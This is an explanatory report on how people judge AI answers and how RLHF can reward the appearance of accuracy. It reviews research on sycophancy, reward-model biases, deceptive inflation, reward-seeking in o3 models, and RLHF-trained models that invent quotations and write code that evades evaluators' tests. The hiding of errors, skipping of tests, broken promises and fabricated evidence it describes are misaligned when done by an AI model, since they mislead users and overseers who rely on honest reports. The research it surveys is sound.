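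People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom about 95% said they checked answers some of the time and only 39 people said they never did. Both can be true if people check only a few answers that matter to them.

### Right answers with the wrong sources

A product can get better at answering correctly while getting worse at citing sources that support its answers, or the reverse. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, gives the results. The last row of this table is derived from the other two.

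| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers whose links did not fully support them | 37% | 56% |
| All answers that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Accuracy rose by six points, but the share of answers that a user could confirm by following the links fell by about fourteen points. Someone who took the presence of links as proof would not have noticed the drop.

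Google's system gave some wrong answers with weak sources and others with good ones. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it answered 1987 instead of 1986 and linked to a Facebook post with no date, a travel blog that was vague about the date and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it answered that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the right page, which listed him.

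Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also used AI to grade the answers, which may have introduced mistakes. Neither problem obviously explains why accuracy and source support moved in opposite directions, although a change in how the grader judged "full" support could explain it.

The rate of unsupported material depends heavily on whether a study counts single claims or whole answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's medical summaries that assesses sources, support and accuracy separately, cites a study of non-medical searches in which 11% of claims lacked support. That figure can't be compared directly with the 56%, which counts whole answers. If each claim in an answer had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would have at least one unsupported claim 56% of the time.

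The term "incorrect" can also mislead. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims against the pages that Google cited for them, and classed a claim as "incorrect" if a cited page directly contradicted it. A true claim could therefore be classed as "incorrect" because a cited page was wrong, while a false claim that repeated the page's error would pass.

### Chat delivery, disclaimers and verification buttons

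The way text appears on the screen can affect how much people believe it. In an experiment in Germany, 1,059 people read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some saw it all at once under headings, while others saw it unfold as a chat, with signs that someone was typing. People who saw the chat version found the information more objective and credible, and trusted its source more. This happened whether the researchers attributed the text to a chatbot or to a human scientist, so the effect does not depend on beliefs about AI.

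Many chatbots always display a warning that they can make mistakes. The same German researchers tested a similar notice on another 508 people. Half were told that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how credible people found the information or how trustworthy they found the chatbot. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

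More than half of the participants failed a question about the notice, which suggests that they had ignored or forgotten it. But leaving them out didn't change the result. The chatbot's information was correct, so a drop in belief would not have been an improvement, and the experiment can't show how a disclaimer affects belief in a wrong answer. Still, a notice that looks the same beside every answer doesn't indicate which ones to doubt, so if it worked, it would lower *T* as well as *F*.

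In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 participants each asked a chatbot one health question. The chatbot always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. As mentioned earlier, people trusted the more conversational chatbot more, apparently because its style weakened their sense that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement.

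The researchers also divided participants into four groups. One got no help with checking, one saw a small warning icon, one could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and one had to click it before going on. Belief in the false information fell only among people who used the button. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants who had the choice used it.

That is far more than the 10% of answers whose links people inspected in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. But these participants had only one answer to check, and they believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. People who ask a chatbot dozens of questions a week may not keep checking as often. *The Decision to Verify* found that whether people check depends largely on the person, so an optional button may mostly be used by people who would have checked anyway. People who choose to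 click may also already be more sceptical, which would make the button look more effective than it is.

Every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as success. A button that made people doubt everything would have done equally well. Researchers have to test a tool on both true and false answers to know whether it helps people tell them apart.

### Which changes inform and which only persuade

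An interface feature can help people judge an answer only if what they see differs between right and wrong answers. A standing disclaimer, a chat-like delivery and a randomly chosen popularity figure don't differ in this way, so they can only raise or lower trust regardless of whether the answer is right. People can use a true figure for overall accuracy to judge the system as a whole, but not a particular answer. Moving the threshold changes which mistakes users encounter, and they need both error rates to know whether the change suits them.

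Confidence labels and citations can inform readers or mislead them. A "high confidence" label is informative if it appears mostly on correct answers, but misleading if it appears on every answer. A citation informs readers who open it and find the evidence. It gives other readers no information about the answer's accuracy unless the system adds links only where it has good support.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that were easier to use. Its chatbot answers questions about data, and its citations open a small window showing the steps of the analysis and their results. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than without any explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. Together, these effects would raise *T* and lower *F*. Showing people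 the analysis code did less to help them spot incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to read.

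## How does training on human judgements reward the appearance of accuracy?

Length and confident wording influence the people who rate a language model's answers for its developer, much as they influence other readers. RLHF turns these raters' choices into a score and trains the model to give high-scoring answers more often. If the score depends on tone as well as correctness, training changes both, and it may change tone far more.

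### The three steps of RLHF

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, training a reward model on people's preferences, and adjusting the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

Raters usually choose between two answers at a time. The reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

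P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first answer scores 0.8 higher, it is 69%, and if it scores 2 higher, it is 88%. To train the reward model, developers adjust it to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −average of log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss falls as the reward model assigns higher probability to the raters' choices. It has no term for whether the chosen answer was true, so truth affects the scores only as far as it influenced those choices.

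In the last step, developers look for a new model π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model π₀. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much this drift costs. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution:

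π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows the direction in which training shifts the probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The shortcut is derived from the same formulas, so a bias in the raters' choices enters in the same way.

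### Correctness, human ratings and the trained proxy

"Reward" can refer to three things here: whether an answer matches an answer key (true correctness), how good people judge the answer to be (the human rating), or the reward model's prediction of that rating (the trained proxy). Developers may want correctness, but they collect ratings and train the AI model to maximise the proxy.

A reward model's scores can differ from human ratings because the model has learned from a limited number of comparisons and may have picked up a shortcut. More comparisons can help with that, but not with mistakes in the ratings themselves. If raters regularly choose confident wrong answers, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give those answers high scores.

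Asking raters to look specifically for errors may not solve this either. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of a model's texts and found that it distorted people's error annotations as well as their general preferences. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underrepresented factual ones.

### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct and 30% are confidently worded, and that confident answers are correct as often as the others. The table compares two reward models at β = 0.2. Both add 0.8 for confident wording, and one also adds 0.2 for correctness.

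| Share of all answers | Before training | Reward for confidence only | Reward for confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 18% | 58% | 77% |
| Confident and wrong | 12% | 38% | 19% |
| Not confident, correct | 42% | 2% | 3% |
| Not confident, wrong | 28% | 2% | 1% |
| **All confident answers** | **30%** | **96%** | **96%** |
| **All correct answers (accuracy)** | **60%** | **60%** | **80%** |

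Training with the first reward model multiplies the odds of confident wording by exp(0.8/0.2), or about 55. This increase is the same for correct and wrong answers, so accuracy doesn't change. Training with the second also multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7, which raises accuracy to 80%. Whether training improves accuracy therefore depends on how well the reward distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

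These rewards correspond to fairly mild preferences. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.8 means that raters choose the confident wording in 69% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, while a difference of 0.2 means that they choose the correct answer in 55%. Training on the 69% preference produces a model that sounds confident 96% of the time.

Even the second reward model raises the share of answers that are both confident and wrong, from 12% to 19%. The two outcomes also can't be distinguished by their approval rates. If users accept 90% of confident answers and 60% of the rest, whether right or wrong, approval rises from 69% to 89% in both cases.

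The example assumes that confidence and correctness are unrelated before training. If the confident answers were right only 50% of the time, rewarding confidence alone would lower accuracy to 51%. If they were right 80% of the time, it would raise accuracy to 79%, because confidence would then be a useful sign of correctness. More generally, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a property of answers more common if it correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers, and less common if it correlates negatively.

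A smaller β strengthens the effect of everything the reward favors. With β at 0.1, the second reward model would bring accuracy to 92% and confident wording to almost 100%. A developer who sees accuracy improving may therefore have a reason to train harder, even though this also removes nearly all expressions of doubt.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether real ratings contain such a bias. It examined sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of correctness. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen.

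Predictions of which answer a rater would choose, based on the answers' features, were right 71% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But raters also tended to favour truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for comments. The reward model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction in 95% of cases. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

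The 95% figure is probably so high in large part because the brief corrections lacked detail. The agreeing answers also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. The 45% figure is better evidence because both answers in that comparison gave supporting arguments.

Crowdworkers compared answers that agreed with a user's misconception with answers that corrected it and explained why. They generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and some found the false argument more convincing even though they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs and so had no personal reason to want agreement.

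Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the researchers measured. Some kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

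The reward model also picked truthful answers more often when the researchers began the conversation it was scoring with a request for truthfulness. That suggests it could partly detect the truth but normally gave it too little weight.

Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than it seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user in three datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had analysed.

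| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | No difference | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers, also used by Sharma and colleagues) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users voting on answers) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for more agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was true, but this varied by dataset. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of about 2 points in Community Alignment. The preference therefore seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do.

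Even a weak preference can be harmful, because training can amplify it. In HH-RLHF, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly that preference, the formula with β at 0.2 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about six. This estimate is rough because the answers also differed in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of correct claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

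### Biases in reward models

In the worked example, the reward model added the same amount for confidence whether or not the answer was right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found something close to this in real reward models. The researchers attached a high or a low confidence score to otherwise identical answers, and the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer.

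In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. They added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models gave wrong answers higher scores without these words than with them. When the words were added only to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it out fell by an average of 22.6%.

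The reward models also sometimes favored wrong answers that the user had suggested. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the wrong answer then scored higher than the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time.

The results on length were less uniform. An older reward model favoured long answers, as critics of RLHF would expect. Several newer ones penalised them, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model favours long answers just because raters do.

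Some of these biases are easy to reduce. For hedging, the researchers compared each reward model's internal activity on answers with and without the doubtful phrase. They then removed the direction of the average difference from that activity before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the reward models favoured direct wording on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording on questions they got wrong. Similar corrections reduced the biases for length and for an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed between 69% and 70%.

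When applied to sycophancy, the same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This may be because agreeing with a user who is right is a sign of a good answer, so a reward model can't simply ignore agreement.

Fein and colleagues didn't test whether language models pick up these biases during training, but Shapira and colleagues came closer to doing so. They took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model, and for each one generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward model gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. When they used best-of-N sampling with another model, sycophancy rose with N on those questions and fell on the rest, as their theory predicted. So a reward model can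 make a language model less truthful on a large minority of questions while making it more truthful on the rest.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The effect is small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to cause it. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

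### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Raters can also misjudge an answer because they can't see how the system produced it. For example, a chatbot may read ten web pages and show the user only a summary. The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were in a similar position because they lacked time.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of a system's behaviour. Let *G* be the true value of everything the system did, and *G*_obs the value an evaluator would expect, given what they can see and what they believe about the rest. If the evaluator's choices depend on *G*_obs, RLHF trains the system to maximise *G*_obs rather than *G*.

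When *G*_obs is higher than *G*, the evaluator overestimates the system, and when it is lower, the evaluator underestimates it. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong, each by comparison with another way of behaving, such as the best possible one:

- Deceptive inflation means that the system makes evaluators overestimate it more, on average, and looks better to them as a result.
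- Overjustification means that the system makes evaluators underestimate it less, on average, but does worse work in order to achieve this.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has two pieces of software to install, and the evaluator sees only a log. Installing the first is worth 1 point. The total is 11 if the assistant also installs the second, −4 if the second installation fails, and −5 if it fails and the assistant hides the error message. A log with no message about the second installation could mean that the assistant never tried it, or that the assistant tried, failed and hid the error.

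The table shows two versions of this example. In version one, the second installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In version two, the second installation works only 10% of the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log puts that chance at 90%.

| | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Installation works 50% of the time, trusting evaluator** | | |
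| Stop after the first installation | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try the second and log any error | **3.5** | 3.5 |
| Try the second and hide any error | 3.0 | **4.5** |
| **Installation works 10% of the time, suspicious evaluator** | | |
| Stop after the first installation | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Try the second and log any error | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try the second and hide any error | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first version, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The evaluator allows for a hidden failure, but gives it too low a probability to discourage hiding. With these values, hiding errors stops increasing the assistant's reward only when that probability is above 5 in 6.

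In the second version, the assistant should stop after the first installation, but a silent log would look suspicious. RLHF teaches it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better than a possible hidden one. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps. So making evaluators more suspicious is not a complete solution.

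The researchers prove that if RLHF selects behaviour that is not truly the best, and the best behaviour would not have earned the top rating, then the selected behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This result holds provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It assumes unlimited comparisons and evaluators whose beliefs don't adapt to the system. If evaluators knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, their errors would cancel out on average and the problem would disappear. Real evaluators are unlikely to know exactly how a model behaves while it is still changing in training.

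### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

None of this requires the model to have information about its grader. But a model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Their study, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, appeared on OpenAI's alignment blog on 21 July 2026.

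One example comes from a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training. The user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt contained a stray block of data indicating that a "grader" rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect. As the abstract of Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which graders reward one style of Python code, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants a different style. A second copy got the same kind of documents with the preferences swapped. They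 then measured

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses a style that its grader rewards) − (how often the second copy uses that style, which its grader does not reward)

The gap is large and positive if a model follows the grader, and negative if it follows the other authority. Using two opposite copies matters because frequent mentions of a style in the documents could be enough to make a single copy adopt it.

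The gap tended to be larger in versions of o3 saved later in reinforcement learning, across the several versions tested. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish. According to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news article about the paper, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that graders reward finishing the task no matter what, and 9% of the time when they implied that graders reward honesty.

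These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. The study also measured coding style and honesty, not the accuracy of answers. It is relevant here because, as Højmark and colleagues write, a model with an imperfect grader "can pursue what looks correct over what is correct". Such a model might also answer more carefully when it recognises that a test is graded than it does elsewhere, which would make the test a poor guide to its accuracy in use.

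It isn't clear how widespread this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a small replication attempt that did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable grader gap.

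### When a computer can check the answer

Developers can train models on some kinds of questions without human ratings. A program can check the answer to a maths problem against the known solution, or run tests on code. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards as the newest of the main parts of post-training, used alongside RLHF. Developers still use RLHF to teach style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

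If a check always identifies correct answers, training puts little pressure on the model to seem accurate. In the worked example, if correct answers earn a reward of 1 and confident wording earns nothing, accuracy rises from 60% to over 99%, while the share of confident answers stays at 30%.

If the check is imperfect, training again rewards some answers that only appear correct. For example, if the check passes every correct answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, training raises accuracy to 93%, a large real gain. But 94% of the remaining wrong answers now pass the check, compared with 10% before. A developer who used the same check to measure progress would see a pass rate of more than 99%.

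This calculation only covers changes in how common existing kinds of answer are, but a model can also find new ways to pass. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to mark difficult software tests as "skip". Developers seem to be getting better at preventing such tricks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

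Checking correctness also doesn't ensure that a model expresses the right amount of confidence. If only the final answer counts, a wrong answer given with certainty is penalised no more than one given with doubt. One remedy is to have the model state the probability that its answer is correct and penalise it using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% gives an average penalty of 0.40, while claiming 60% gives the lowest possible average, 0.24.

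*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on small language models. Models trained with Brier-type rewards were well calibrated, while schemes that did less to discourage unjustified confidence left models overconfident. A human preference for confident wording has the opposite effect to Brier-type rewards, making a model's stated confidence less informative.

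This remedy requires an answer key during training. There usually isn't one for a summary of a legal dispute or advice about a job offer, so developers still have to rely on someone's judgement.

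## Has feedback training been shown to mislead evaluators?

In the best-known experiment, feedback training made wrong answers more convincing to people. A re-examination found that, in much of the experiment, the reward did not use the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. So it is unclear how often ordinary training has the same effect.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 case in which people trained a system to grasp objects with a claw by comparing pairs of video clips and choosing the better attempt. They saw the claw from only one camera angle, and the system learned to place it between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested whether RLHF has a similar effect on written answers and computer programs.

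### How the experiment worked

The written questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic tasks.

Wen and colleagues started with two small open models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They trained each to imitate good examples, then used RLHF. For the questions, they tried both a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one, trained on users' votes from Chatbot Arena.

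The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. In a pilot, people had judged programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's judgments (0.63).

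Thirty-five people hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers. Ten university students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had first hired 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a training round, including some who simply agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical users.

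Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the full passage beside it, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per dataset. They didn't know which model had produced each output, and nobody judged the same question twice. Correct verdicts paid more than wrong ones, for example $3 instead of $1.50 for judging an answer.

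### Approval rose, mostly for wrong answers

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The table shows how people's verdicts changed. The last two rows are calculated from the changes in approval and wrong verdicts, treating correctness as constant.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
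| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in wrong outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| Change in right outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | −5 | +1 | 0 |

Accepting one more output raises approval, but it adds a wrong verdict if the output is wrong and removes one if the output is right. Comparing the changes in approval and wrong verdicts therefore shows whether the extra approval went to right or wrong outputs. For programs, essentially all of it went to wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, people accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and the accuracy of their verdicts fell below 50%.

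Error rates rose for most evaluators: 71% and 76% of those judging answers, depending on the reward, and 90% of those judging programs. The statistical evidence for programs is weaker because only ten people judged them (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for both sets of answers). Evaluators kept up their effort after RLHF, using the full three minutes for answers from both models and spending slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, against 540 before).

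Evaluators also reported more confidence in wrong outputs after RLHF, but this result means less than it seems to because the payments rewarded correct judgments, not accurate reports of confidence. Someone who thought a program 60% likely to be correct would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against treating the reported confidence levels as probabilities.

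The researchers also trained models on true correctness, to see whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. But approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. In the question task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so the arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often marked "unsure".

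### What changed in the answers and programs

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions became more convincing. Before RLHF, they were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model also picked real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked the passage.

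RLHF also removed some signs of a bad argument. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it kept to its choice, and its reasoning errors were less obvious.

On programming tasks, the evaluators' own tests became less useful for catching errors after RLHF. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from afterwards could pass all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. In one example, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite and the earlier one passed 58.3%, yet only the earlier one failed an evaluator's test. The model was not given the evaluators' tests in training, but it was rewarded for passing easy tests, and the evaluators' tests were also easy.

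The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely more on those tests. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding such mistakes is good, but it leaves evaluators with fewer clues that the rest of the program is wrong.

### The missing stories

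In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how much of this came from RLHF itself. While trying to build on the experiment, they reran its question-answering part and found that each trained model chose the same answer about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues had started from already chose B 88.5% of the time.

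The reason was in the code, which gave the model only the opening of each story during RLHF, fewer than 500 tokens out of several thousand. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened stories contained enough information to determine the right answer, and found that they did not for 86 to 88% of the questions.

The reward models scored each argument without seeing the story, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true to the text, and they did not penalise the model for inventing quotations. On most questions the model had no way to work out the right answer, and the reward models could not have identified it either.

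A careful reader of the original paper might have suspected this from the appendix on training data, which lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage. That omission is not conclusive, because the appendix also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, and the language model did receive part of it.

### Running the training again

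Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because it could handle longer texts. They also instructed the language model to reason before choosing an answer, and the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story.

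To find out how much the full stories mattered, they also ran a version in which they kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model.

| | Accuracy | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| New model and instructions, stories still missing or shortened | Little better than chance | No |
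| New model and instructions, full stories | 49% → 72% | No |

The gain in accuracy clearly depended on the full stories. When the model could find the right answer and the reward could distinguish it from wrong ones, RLHF made the model answer correctly much more often.

The middle row is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues found that the mismatch between reward and accuracy disappeared while the information was still missing. This doesn't support their claim that the missing information entirely explains the mismatch in the original experiment. The new model or the new instructions must have played a part, but the researchers did not test these separately. They take the disappearance as a sign that the original result is fragile.

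They also define the problem more narrowly than this report does, as a reward that rises while accuracy falls. If accuracy stays near chance while the arguments become more convincing, people will still approve more answers without the model getting better, which is what Wen and colleagues reported. Only human evaluators could show whether that happened in the middle row, and the re-examination had none.

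It also covered only one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. Each run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget. The task-specific reward model also lacked the stories, both in its own training and during RLHF, so the same criticism very likely applies to that setting.

The programming result is more trustworthy, although that part of the experiment had only ten evaluators. The reward depended on running the program, so it measured correctness to some degree. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but the researchers would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

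### The original authors' reply

The original authors dispute that these features are bugs. They replied that they left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check a long text for every answer. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens long inputs. Leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many others do not. The authors added that they had never instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly.

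The first argument has some merit, because a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read and an evaluator with three minutes can't read all of it. But even a hurried evaluator can search the text for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Imitating a hurried evaluator also doesn't require hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question. Shortened inputs are common, but that doesn't show that shortening often removes the answer, as it did here for more than four questions in five.

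The reply also describes the experiment as a "model organism", meaning an example of a problem that researchers build in order to study it. The paper had presented its pipeline as a standard one, in contrast to earlier work that used deliberately flawed rewards. On this new reading, the experiment shows that RLHF can mislead people when the reward can't detect many wrong answers, but not that this is the normal result of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

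### Later experiments with people

No direct replication with human evaluators and the full stories seems to have appeared by December 2026. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later experiment, reported in *RLHS*. They trained a chatbot to advise shoppers about products such as televisions. The chatbot always had the full table of product features, so it could not fail for lack of information. The shoppers could not see the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

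The researchers trained one version of the model on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the shopper had learned something about how the purchase turned out. A larger AI model played the shopper during training. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement, such as an 8K screen.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
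|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

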